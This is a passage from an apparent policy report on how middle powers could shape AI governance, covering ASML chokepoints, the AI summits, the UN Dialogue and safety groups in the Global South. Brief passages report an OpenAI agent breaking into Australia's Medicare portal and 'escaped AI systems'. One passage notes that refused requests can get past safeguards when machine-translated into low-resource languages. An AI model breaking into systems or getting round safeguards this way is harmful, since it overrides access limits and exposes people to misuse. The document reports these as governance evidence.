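ASML relies on other countries too. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of about 5,000 suppliers, including the German companies Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, and Trumpf, which makes the lasers. This network makes ASML's machines hard to copy. It also means Germany could block them, and so could the United States, since ASML builds the light source in San Diego.

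A middle power can't easily target the United States with a supply cut-off. If the Netherlands withheld chipmaking machines, TSMC in Taiwan would be hurt first. Taiwan has the most leverage because it could stop shipping chips to Nvidia. But it is also the least likely to do so, since it relies on American support against a Chinese invasion and has the most to lose from a quarrel with Washington.

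The Netherlands has a more usable threat against Washington, which is to relax its controls on sales to China. Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* argues that even signalling this would shift the balance overnight, because the United States would lose one of its few effective limits on Chinese AI. But the threat is dangerous for AI safety, because carrying it out would speed up China, the second-largest competitor in the race, without requiring any safety commitments in return.

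### How quickly a cut-off would bite

Withholding new EUV machines would take effect slowly, because chip factories would keep using the ones they have. It would mostly limit expansion, probably after a year or more, since new machines take a long time to install and bring into full production.

Withdrawing maintenance would work faster. Evertiq's *ASML*, citing Bloomberg, reports that ASML told the Dutch government it could disable its EUV machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. A remote shutdown might not be necessary, since the machines would stop working without specialist maintenance. But stopping the machines would also cut off the supply of advanced chips to Europe, Japan and everyone else.

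Even a complete halt in chip production would leave existing data centres running. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. If American computing power would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, American developers would have 40% of what they had planned after one year without new chips, and 16% after two. This would be a severe slowdown, but they would start with five times China's computing power. A developer that thought it was 18 months from superintelligence might decide to continue with the chips it already had.

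The leverage is also slowly weakening. ORF Middle East's *ASML Bottleneck* cites a Reuters report from December 2025 that China had built a prototype EUV machine, which was not yet commercially viable. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. Gilli and colleagues doubt that having a machine would let Chinese engineers reproduce it, because each one depends on so many specialised suppliers.

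### What retaliation would cost

Washington is already putting pressure on the Netherlands, an ally that controls a chokepoint. In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would force the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their export controls on China or face American restrictions on their equipment. The Dutch company ASML already can't sell extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China, and the bill would also stop it from selling older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines there. According to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*, the bill would also restrict servicing, spare parts and software for the hundreds of DUV machines already in China.

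*ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) reports that China accounts for about a fifth of the company's revenue. Reiners thought the MATCH Act was unlikely to pass until the Megaspeed scandal strengthened its supporters, and it may now become part of the annual defence bill. The White House would still decide how strictly to apply it.

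The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that his government opposed the bill. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that draws on Reuters and Bloomberg, reports that he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop it. If it passed, he would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider EU countermeasures. Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) adds that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, defended Europe's existing controls as effective. The Netherlands has perhaps the best chokepoint in the world, but it is lobbying Congress against the bill and apparently hasn't asked for guaranteed AI access in return.

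China can retaliate too. When Beijing restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American trade measures, European companies suffered as well. Reiners expects Beijing to make an example of the Netherlands if ASML stops servicing its machines in China.

According to Brookings, Washington could punish a coalition of middle powers by adding conditions to export licences for AI chips, tightening the terms of cloud contracts, imposing tariffs on semiconductors or using its military alliances to discourage members. Brookings therefore advises these countries not to treat their supply positions as weapons. It thinks mutual dependence gives everyone a reason for restraint.

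### Incentives to defect

ControlAI and Conjecture's agreement is the most exposed to defection, because everyone shares the benefit of each member's sacrifice. If the agreement lowers the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points and 30 members contribute equally, one withdrawal raises the risk by 0.1 points. For a government that values its country's future at 30 years of GDP, that added risk is equivalent to losing 3% of one year's GDP (0.001 × 30). It should leave if American retaliation for staying would cost more than that. If its ministers think the agreement reduces the risk by only a tenth as much, retaliation costing more than 0.3% of GDP would be enough to justify leaving. South Korea's exports to the United States alone are worth about 7% of its GDP.

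The agreement depends on some members more than others. It could survive without Portugal but would lose much of its force without the Netherlands, so Washington would put most of its pressure on the Dutch. The drafters concede that the first version of their proposal doesn't deal with separate American offers to individual members. They suggest heavy penalties for leaving, but also think the agreement can hold only if governments are convinced that superintelligence threatens their countries' existence. A government that believed this would be hard to win over with American offers, but few governments seem convinced.

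Japan, South Korea and the EU are among the 24 signatories of Pax Silica, an American initiative on secure AI supply chains. According to Brookings, a draft State Department letter reported by Reuters warns that signing is incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters could not determine whether the department would send the letter. A pact to withhold chips from the United States would certainly conflict with Washington's expectations.

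Forethought's bargain has a different weakness, which is that any ally can get a better deal by settling with Washington first, leaving worse terms for those who settle last. Washington can also break its promise once it no longer needs its allies, which is why Forethought wants kill switches. Leicht's defences barely depend on cooperation between countries, since a repaired power grid protects a country whatever its neighbours do. His $500 billion model project would need that cooperation, and governments would argue over who pays and where the data centres go. EU members already compete over the same things.

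### National interest and time

Ministers would be most easily persuaded by Leicht's plan, followed by Carnegie's, because both begin with what the country needs. Forethought's goal would appeal to any government that fears dependence, but the threats in its plan would frighten those that rely on American troops. ControlAI and Conjecture could reply that avoiding extinction is in every country's interest. Leicht answers that nobody has got far in persuading a government of this, and so far he is right.

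Still, Leicht's plan does the least about misalignment. Someone who thinks misalignment is the main danger could reasonably prefer a plan with a 2% chance of preventing it to one that reliably protects against smaller harms. But a failed campaign may use up influence that would have been useful later, and nobody knows how much.

Treaties take years even with powerful sponsors. Governments began serious negotiations on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1965 and it took effect in 1970, with both Washington and Moscow in favour. The plan from ControlAI and Conjecture would have no superpower backing. The two groups recognise this problem and expect diplomacy and trade measures to be enough only if countries act early, because a superpower that thinks superintelligence is two or three years away may accept enormous economic losses to get there, leaving only the threat of force to stop it.

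Delay also weakens Forethought's plan, because the allies lose bargaining power as American AI improves. But the plan is quicker to start, since one government can sign a data-centre contract with one company. Basic cyber defences can help within a year, but a four-year programme to build frontier models would be too late if transformative AI arrived in 2028. If it took ten years to arrive, all four plans would have enough time, and the obstacles would be mainly political.

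### The call for proposals

Astralis Foundation argues that middle powers can contribute through their role in chipmaking, their capital and markets, their technical talent, and their ability to act as neutral evaluators or help verify agreements. It cites the European and British precedents and the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda that Singapore drew up with scientists from the United States, China and other countries. Astralis also ran a $10 million call for proposals with Macroscopic, which is a small test of whether anyone can turn such ideas into projects.

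Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million, so the money could pay for anything from five large projects to about 100 small ones. The call covers five kinds of work:

- making governments and the public recognise the stakes
- building leverage
- using leverage to make AI safer
- helping the great powers coordinate
- bringing more people into the field

The call for proposals' examples of middle powers are the UK, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the EU. Proposals about other plausible middle powers were welcome, but most recipient states would struggle to qualify. The whole budget is about 0.5% of what Manifund expects funders to give to AI safety in 2026.

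Leicht advises the call, as do Bengio and Anderljung, who both helped write the European Code of Practice, which Leicht doubts was worth the effort. Two of the call's five kinds of work are aimed at the great powers, which seems to contradict his advice. But he had asked funders to launch calls like this one, he allows that middle powers might regain some influence over AI development once they are in a stronger position, and an adviser doesn't have to agree with every grant.

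Applications closed on 23 October. Astralis promised final decisions within eight weeks, by 18 December, and appeared to have named no grantees by early December.

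## The AI summits and the United Nations process

Most of the plans for middle powers need many governments to agree, and governments already have two forums for reaching agreement. One is a series of AI summits, which began in Britain in 2023 by focusing on the dangers of the most advanced systems and now covers almost every subject connected with AI. The other is a United Nations process, open to every member state, which first met in July 2026. The record of these meetings is the best available evidence on whether governments achieve more for safety in a small group or a large one, which anyone deciding where to spend effort needs to know.

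### Four summits

| Summit | Who took part | What they agreed on safety | What they later kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU; heads of leading AI companies | A declaration that names loss of control among the risks and promises cooperation; a scientific survey of the evidence | Bengio and colleagues published the survey in 2025 and 2026; several governments set up testing institutes |
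| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU, ministers from more countries, 16 developers | Developers promised to set risk limits and hold back models that exceed them | By February 2025 six developers had fully met their promises, four had partly met them and six had fallen short |
| Paris, February 2025 | Over 100 countries; about 60 signed the statement, including China but not the United States or the UK | A passing reference to Bletchley's aims | Nothing specific to keep |
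| New Delhi, February 2026 | Over 100 countries; 86 signed the declaration, including the United States and China | General support for secure and trustworthy AI; developers promised to share usage data and test models in more languages | By June the organisers were collecting shared testing tools, without enough money to develop new ones |

The Seoul promises were the most demanding. According to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, the companies agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, to define which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the intolerable level. The scores in the table come from a civil-society tracker, cited by ITU, that checked the companies after their deadline of 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. A year later, IAPS noted that several companies still had not published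 the safety frameworks they had pledged.

A full score on the tracker means that a company wrote its limits down, not that it would hold back a profitable model. Anthropic did hold back Mythos Preview in April 2026, but it had published a safety framework before the Seoul summit and might have made the same decision without the summit. The summits' commitments probably mattered more as a basis for law. Velasco and colleagues write that they gave the European Code of Practice something to build on, and companies can now be fined for breaching the duties behind that code.

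The tone changed at the Paris summit. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes the American vice-president, JD Vance, as saying he was not there to talk about AI safety. The UK refused to sign the summit's statement because it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. The United States also refused, which observers attributed partly to the statement's language on diversity.

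The United States did sign the New Delhi declaration, but Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) describes it as containing no concrete commitments to regulate, and IAPS points out that it does not mention frontier AI. Yet at the same summit, Sam Altman suggested that early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thought human-level AI could arrive within five years.

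### Whether size was to blame

Many people who work on AI governance think the summits became less effective because they grew. Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much*, published just before the Delhi meeting, argues that the relatively small groups at Bletchley and Seoul won concrete commitments and that nobody expected any from Delhi. India had set up seven working groups, on subjects from human capital to economic development. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the dialogue group AI Safety Connect, feared that this would dilute what Bletchley had started.

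The table fits that explanation, but four meetings are too few to prove it, and some of the details suggest another cause. The biggest drop came between Seoul and Paris, after the United States had changed government. RUSI cites a report in The Times that American officials had insisted that the Paris statement not mention existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. They would presumably have made the same demand in a meeting of ten countries. Bletchley was not limited to rich countries either, since Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed its declaration.

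The strongest promises at the Seoul summit also came from companies, so they depended little on how many governments attended. The choice of host mattered a great deal. Britain had built its summit around frontier risks, while France and India wanted to attract investment and customers. India announced more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges during its summit.

### The Indian organisers' defence

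Abhishek Singh, who runs the Indian government's AI programme and helped organise the summit, told Transformer that the safety and security of frontier models would "remain on the table". He added that the conversation had moved on from Bletchley and that in two years the worst had not happened.

Singh and Ravindran (2026) go further in the Carnegie India podcast *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, rejecting the idea that the Delhi summit left safety behind. Nidhi Singh interviews Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist in Chennai who chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, with Brazil and Japan as co-chairs. He estimates that more than 60% of the events dealt with access, safety, cross-border collaboration and related matters. That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a session on cheaper computing would count towards it.

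His group produced the Trusted AI Commons, an online collection of tests and good practice for countries with little money or data, and a note on the issues that any national AI policy should cover. Twenty-two countries endorsed the note, about a quarter as many as signed the declaration. Ravindran says that hardly any of them would have supported a more prescriptive text. He also says that the organisers deliberately kept the companies' promises light, and that two companies still declined to sign.

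So safety stayed on the agenda, but it mostly meant systems that work reliably for their users. That work is useful, since tests in Hindi or Swahili can reveal safeguards that fail outside English and leave models open to misuse. But the official texts did nothing about loss of control, and Singh's remark that the worst had not happened looked worse after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, less than seven weeks after the summit closed. By June, Ravindran himself was calling AI's ability to find and exploit software flaws alarming for any complacent country, and he worried that India depended on foreign models to defend itself.

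That worry undermines the usual contrast between safety and access. A country without access to the best models cannot use them to repair its own software, so an Indian official who asks for access may also be asking for protection.

### The panel, the Dialogue and the red lines

UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact of 2024 to create two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and gathers evidence roughly as the UN's climate panel does. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly set up by resolution, is a recurring meeting where governments and others compare experience and, according to ITU, build common approaches. Neither body can issue rules, inspect companies or give orders to governments.

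Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* reports that, days before the first Dialogue, the panel described a dilemma for governments: good rules on AI depend on evidence, and that evidence may arrive only after the chance to prevent harm has passed. The panel's preliminary report counted more than 40 types of governance instrument worldwide, most of them voluntary and most applied inside companies. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) lists some of the harms the panel identified, including AI-generated images of child abuse, the environmental cost of data centres, and a lack of good ways to evaluate autonomous agents. Of these, only the lack of good evaluations bears much on misalignment. The survey that came out of Bletchley covers loss of control in far more depth, but it has no mandate from the General Assembly.

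The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Earlier that year, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had warned against letting the Dialogue become two days of scripted national statements. Even three-minute statements from all 163 delegations would have taken more than eight hours.

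The co-chairs published a summary of the main themes, including infrastructure, human rights and the protection of children. The main proposal was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives without creating a global regulator. Chatham House thinks this could help countries outside the superpowers' rivalry align their rules. It likes Costa Rica's idea of agreeing on a minimum by 2027 that includes shared terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that one regulator can pass to another. It also says the process cannot constrain the United States or China.

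The United States and China treat the UN very differently. Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser who led the American delegation, said in Delhi that the Trump administration would "totally reject global governance of AI" (SpaceDaily). That same day António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, presented the new panel as a way to make human control of AI a technical reality. The United States prefers groups it leads, such as Pax Silica. According to *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026), the G7 was discussing in June which "trusted partners" should have access to American models.

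China warmly endorses the UN. At the Dialogue, its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, called the UN the main channel for AI governance and stressed help for poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). He added that countries should be free to choose AI products without pressure to take sides, a position that also promotes Chinese models. China has also proposed its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

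China gives up little by supporting the UN process while the UN has no power to inspect anyone. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model parameters and training methods. The US and Chinese governments may therefore be closer on binding rules than their speeches suggest.

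In September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the General Assembly, more than 200 scientists, Nobel laureates and former politicians published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a short list of things that AI must never do, or that people must never do with it, and to enforce the list. Their examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and building systems that copy themselves without human control. The petition has no legal force, and with less than a month until the deadline, governments have not agreed on a list. The clearest red line that Washington and Beijing have both accepted, on human control of nuclear launches, came from a meeting between their presidents.

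### Why a say for everyone might make rules work better

Velasco and colleagues define a summit's legitimacy as broad recognition that it is fair, representative and entitled to make decisions about advanced AI. Some people want legitimacy because they expect rules to fail without it. The evidence for this varies with the kind of rule.

Countries that had no say in a rule may refuse to carry it out. Malaysia had no part in drafting the American chip rule of November 2026, and its officials are struggling to enforce it. But Malaysia also earns a great deal from Chinese tenants, and a seat in the negotiations would not replace that income. Velasco and colleagues attribute the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, partly to its narrow scope. Money mattered too, since India and China stayed out until richer members agreed in 1990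 to help pay for substitutes. Having a voice in the negotiations was useful to them mainly because they could ask for that money.

A country left outside an agreement might also host developers who want to avoid its rules. American control of advanced chips currently makes this hard, and the United Arab Emirates, with its planned data-centre campus, is one of the few places they could plausibly go. The danger grows as training a given model gets cheaper. If MIRI's treaty drafters are right that another developer would need a couple of years to catch up with two paused superpowers, an agreement of that length could work with few members, but a twenty-year agreement would need nearly every country.

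Excluded countries could also vote down a later treaty. A treaty conference normally needs two thirds of the votes to adopt a text. If all 193 UN members voted, 65 could block it, and Africa alone has 54 votes. However, Washington and Beijing could sign a treaty first and invite other countries to join afterwards. The United States and the Soviet Union did much the same with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They largely drafted it, and the General Assembly endorsed it in 1968 by 95 votes to 4. Countries without nuclear weapons still won a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of talks on disarmament. A comparable AI treaty would give countries access to the technology in return for restraint.

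Together, these arguments support including the countries whose cooperation a particular rule requires. That means a handful of trading hubs for chip controls, and every country with a DNA supplier for screening DNA orders.

### Whether people at risk have a right to be heard

The moral argument would hold even if a treaty between the United States and China worked perfectly. If a company in California or Beijing lost control of a powerful system, people in Bolivia could die without having been consulted about the risk, which would be unfair. Roughly four in five of the people exposed live under neither government.

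It is less clear what the right entitles people to. If it meant a veto, any one government could block a rule that protected everyone else, which would leave the people at risk worse off. A right to receive warnings and to be heard before others decide is easier to defend. Admitting more delegations would also satisfy the claim only in part, because governments represent their people imperfectly, and a diplomat from a dictatorship may speak only for the dictator.

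Safety advocates who rely on this argument have to accept what the new participants ask for. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that many developing countries put access to AI infrastructure, data and computing ahead of writing their own rules. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asks for financing and measurable progress on existing promises in its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). *The Global South can shape AI in practical terms*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that most people urgently want to know whether the systems they encounter today are reliable and useful, and only then whether AI threatens human existence. Ravindran thinks that opening a summit in India by discussing a tiny probability of extinction would have been the wrong approach, when AI might improve health care for hundreds of millions of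 people.

These governments may have a right to their priorities even if they underestimate the danger. That is uncomfortable for anyone who expects transformative AI within a few years and thinks misalignment is the main threat, because a fair process may spend most of those years on other subjects.

### A small core and a wide second track

Lucia Velasco, of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, and her co-authors propose splitting the summits into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance and safety of advanced AI. Its members would be countries with strong AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, many experts, or serious regulation. Major companies could attend as observers. Track 2 would include many more participants and discuss how AI can serve the public.

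The first track's members would choose each host two years ahead from competing bids and set the safety agenda through a multi-year plan. The previous, current and next hosts would work together to keep promises from lapsing between meetings. The host would set only the second track's agenda. Velasco and colleagues renewed the proposal in July 2026. They argued that growing public participation should not displace sustained work on frontier AI, and asked for a more durable secretariat.

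Velasco justified the smaller group to Transformer by saying that a superpower has no incentive to discuss the security side of AI with a country that lacks comparable technology, and that it would make no sense to tell every government about a model in a particular facility that had shown signs of rogue behaviour.

She is probably right about negotiation but wrong about warnings. Australia has no frontier developer, yet an OpenAI agent broke into its Medicare portal, and the same could happen to any country with a website. Twenty governments can negotiate limits on training while all 193 UN members receive reports of escaped AI systems. At a session in Delhi, the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, said incident reporting was the most important safety infrastructure to build now. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), he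 thought the OECD's common reporting framework could grow into an international response centre.

The suggested membership also has problems. Track 1 would have 16 members, including China, India, the United States and the United Arab Emirates, and would represent nearly half of the world's population. None of the members is in Africa or Latin America, while the EU and its member states would hold six seats. The excluded countries could join the talks about AI's benefits but not those about its dangers, where their moral claim is strongest. The G20 faced a similar complaint and admitted the African Union in 2023. Adding one seat for each missing region would slow the core group only slightly.

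The G20 already resembles this core, since its members include both superpowers, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. If Britain makes progress on its Manchester Compact in 2027, a separate first track may be unnecessary. Neither design solves the harder problem that the American government rejects global governance of AI however many countries take part, though it may object less to a meeting it can dominate.

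### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits would help, whatever their size. In their view, the United States and China have too much to gain from racing, other governments want growth, and international bodies lack power and expertise. Rapid progress may therefore become possible only when an AI disaster makes inaction unacceptable. They point out that the 1986 Chernobyl explosion led to agreement on nuclear safety, and that the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter international rules for banks.

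Some researchers want governments to prepare for an AI crisis by drafting treaties in advance, with red lines already agreed. Testing institutes would get the authority and money to respond in an emergency, and engineers would have procedures for shutting models down. In the researchers' case studies, governments responded best when they could use existing institutions and monitoring systems. This was also true after Chernobyl, when governments adopted conventions on notification and assistance five months after the explosion, through an atomic energy agency that was nearly 30 years old.

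Governments have sometimes reached international agreements without waiting for a catastrophe, however. They adopted the Non-Proliferation Treaty after the Cuban missile crisis and the Montreal Protocol after the discovery of the ozone hole, so a near miss may be enough to prompt them to act.

The incidents of 2026 were an early test of whether such incidents lead to global rules. Australia promised a law after the Medicare breach, and the United States and China set up an incident channel that September. No global rules followed, perhaps because the damage was small. Fear can also drive governments apart. The American order of 12 June, an emergency response to a dangerous model, shut allies out.

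The crisis thesis fits misuse better than misalignment. After a large cyberattack, governments could still meet and agree on rules. If a system permanently escaped human control, they might not get that chance, so people who fear that outcome most cannot plan to learn from it. They might still fund draft treaties and emergency procedures, because a smaller failure could come first.

The best argument for keeping the summits going is that governments would have a forum ready in a crisis. One governance expert told Transformer that governments would be grateful for one if something terrible happened around 2029. The UN's forum has some protection because the General Assembly created it, so the new secretary-general, who takes office in January 2027, cannot simply abolish it. Chatham House warns that it could still become a lower priority.

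### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), and the United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced the plan in Delhi. He said the summit would focus on international law and commonly accepted rules, and he urged smaller nations to "organise", according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. By August the Swiss government had settled on two broader priorities, prosperity from AI and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use, though it may still adapt them.

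Hosts have so much control over the agenda that a few Swiss officials will largely decide whether frontier risks are seriously discussed at the 2027 Geneva summit. The federal department responsible for communications is leading the preparations, and Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, coordinates them for the government. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs. Advising the organisers costs far less than lobbying Congress, and someone in Bern or Geneva is better placed to do it than someone in Washington.

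Working toward another declaration would probably also achieve little. Company promises with a deadline have done more, even though most of the Seoul signatories missed the deadline. A donor could pay a small group to publish, on the day the Geneva summit opens, which companies have kept their promises from Seoul and New Delhi.

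## Safety programmes in Africa, India and Latin America

African governments join international AI negotiations with little technical expertise and almost no exposure to safety research, according to Anthonio Oladimeji's *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people* (2026). Oladimeji works on AI safety in Ibadan, Nigeria, and attends some of the talks through an appointment at the International Telecommunication Union. Small groups in Africa, India and Latin America are trying to supply the missing expertise. A strategy that puts the frontier states first gives these groups the least money, and several rely on volunteers.

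### Training on a few thousand dollars

AI Safety Nigeria's *Learn & Launch* is a proposal, posted on Manifund, for monthly training and mentoring. The group asked for $2,500 for speakers' fees, reading materials, refreshments and students' transport. Four weeks before the deadline in February 2026, nobody had pledged anything. Ayuba Tuodolo, the founder, runs the group with three colleagues, two of whom also work for other non-profits. With almost no outside money, they had held a first training series, started reading groups at two universities and organised Nigeria's first AI safety summit, where the head of the government's technology agency gave the keynote. NCAIR's *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story Ecosystem Compilation* (2026), a government list of Nigerian AI projects, includes the group. The proposal has no information on how many people the group has trained or what they did next.

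Large funders may have ignored it because they handle about $13 million per employee each year, or roughly $6,500 per working hour. At that rate, a $2,500 grant justifies 23 minutes of someone's time, which is hardly enough to read the proposal and call the founder. Mercy Kyalo was in the same position, according to *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)*. Her volunteers had trained 40 people from six countries in 2025, of whom 22 finished. A month before her deadline, she had raised none of the $5,000 she was asking for. A local grantmaker with a small budget could judge such requests far more cheaply than one in San Francisco.

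Kenya's ILINA Program is much better funded, with $369,000 recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, and it concentrates on catastrophic risk. Students and recent graduates took a 12-week seminar in Nairobi or online. Fellows then spent three months working at least 20 hours a week on a mentored research project (ILINA Program, 2024). Topics in ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* include preventing AI-assisted biological attacks and finding ways for poorer countries' governments to make AI development safer. Alumni have gone on to other fellowships, including one at GovAI, a British research centre, but ILINA gives no totals.

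The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) publishes more about its results. Its *Help the Argentinian AI safety community grow* lists four grants totalling $60,500 and a team of 16 volunteers. More than 80 people have taken its courses. Five members, including some of the directors, have full-time safety jobs, and 20 have joined fellowships or training programmes elsewhere. BAISH says its earlier grants could not pay salaries, so the directors hired a part-time operations manager with their own donations.

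Its members also do research. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a survey by a Brazilian researcher, mentions their work on whether people can catch a model misbehaving by reading its reasoning, and their attempt to find weaknesses in a proposed moratorium on superintelligence. Most of this work is done at weekend hackathons, since no university in the region has a laboratory devoted to technical safety.

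### The network launched in New Delhi

The Indian research group Digital Futures Lab took a different approach and set out to join up existing institutions. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026 it launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI with a centre at IIT Madras, the Brazilian institute ITS Rio and two other partners. ("Global South" is a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.) Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists five projects for the first year:

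- tests of how well models work in many languages
- a classification of the harms AI does to women
- advice for governments that buy AI systems
- better methods of evaluation, starting with effects on jobs
- a study of whether AI tools help doctors

None of the five is mainly about catastrophic risk, though tests in more languages could help with misuse. The network has no published budget to compare with the others'.

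Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026) announces a Global South AI Safety Report, due before the Geneva summit in June 2027. The network has also asked the UN's Dialogue for independent evaluation and more attention to the concentration of power.

At the launch, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras pointed out that several such networks were starting at once and asked them to coordinate. Amir Banifatemi, who heads responsible AI at the technology company Cognizant, observed that companies face no penalty for being unsafe. That is a serious problem for a network that mainly produces evidence. If a test in Hindi shows that a model gives dangerous medical advice, the developer can ignore the result unless a government or a large customer objects. The advice on government purchasing may therefore prove the most useful of the five projects.

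### Oladimeji's argument and the replies

Oladimeji calls AI safety a Western conversation, with classic texts from Oxford and Berkeley and conferences in San Francisco and London. Meanwhile, AI is reaching Africa's 1.4 billion people before their governments can oversee it. He says no more than about ten people do AI safety work in Africa, most of them around other jobs.

Readers of the post pointed Oladimeji to ILINA, a hub at the University of Cape Town and a new centre run by the researcher Sumaya Nur Adan. He conceded that more was going on than outsiders could see, and instead criticised the field for failing to notice it. Another reader wanted people to train new models from scratch on more culturally diverse material instead of adapting Western ones. Oladimeji agreed that adapting a Western model is a compromise, but said most research groups in poorer countries could not afford the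 computing needed to train from scratch.

Oladimeji largely agreed with Leicht's essay on middle powers, which a Canadian reader had recommended to him. He said Nigerian officials find talk of existential risk abstract and foreign, while the fear that AI's profits will go to San Francisco and leave Nigeria with the job losses "lands immediately". He hopes to use that fear to build wider knowledge of safety. But it could also make officials want independence from American companies, and a minister who wants that might reasonably prefer Chinese open-weight models, despite the risk of misuse.

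### Everyday harm and catastrophe

Oladimeji's claim that nobody properly tests AI for local harms is mostly about everyday harm. He builds language tools for speakers of Yoruba, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, and often finds that models trained on Western data misread signs of mental distress. At the Delhi launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that some African languages describe a pregnant woman's waters breaking with a phrase that translates literally as "thrown away water", so an AI system could miss an emergency. Mistakes like this could kill people, but they would not spread from one clinic to the rest of the world.

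Gaps in language coverage also make catastrophic misuse easier. The Latin American survey reports that safeguards weaken sharply in languages with little training data, and that fixes made in English often don't carry over. Someone refused help with a weapon in English could machine-translate the request and try again. Hadiya Usman's *Epistemic exclusion of the Hausa language in AI safety* (2026) complains that Hausa, with over 60 million native speakers, has datasets but no exercises in which testers attack models in the language. Such exercises would protect people far outside Nigeria, though they would not prevent misuse of open-weight models.

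Usman, who works on childhood vaccination in northern Nigeria, also has a point about epidemics. Health workers there depend on trust built up in Hausa. While translating a school poster about AI, she found no Hausa word for "prompt" and needed a whole sentence for "deepfake". If an attacker released an engineered virus there, officials would have to explain an unfamiliar danger quickly, in Hausa, to people with good reasons to distrust them. A slow response would endanger other countries too. Work on that problem looks more like public health than AI governance, and health funders may be better at it.

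The claim that talent goes to waste matters for catastrophic risk only if the people trained go on to work on that risk. Demand for training is high. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that a three-month research programme in Cape Town took ten fellows, about 1% of applicants. Some of the rejected applicants must have been good, though they may not all have been African.

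His last claim, that future rules need local supporters, is the hardest to judge. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* explains that a transparency report changes a company's behaviour only where courts, regulators and journalists can act on it. Copying foreign law is therefore not enough, yet the Latin American survey finds that most AI bills in the region copy EU law. They also leave out most of its provisions on frontier models. None sets a threshold for computing power, and only Brazil's mentions systemic risk.

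Local experts could write better laws, but these would mainly protect people from everyday harm. Support from governments such as Nigeria's or Colombia's would do most to reduce catastrophic risk if a treaty needed dozens of governments to carry it out. Such a treaty is many years away at best. Oladimeji replies that catastrophe could also come gradually, as weak governments hand over decisions to AI and people lose the ability to object. This is plausible, but it would threaten the whole world only if stronger governments did the same.

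### How Coefficient Giving divides the two

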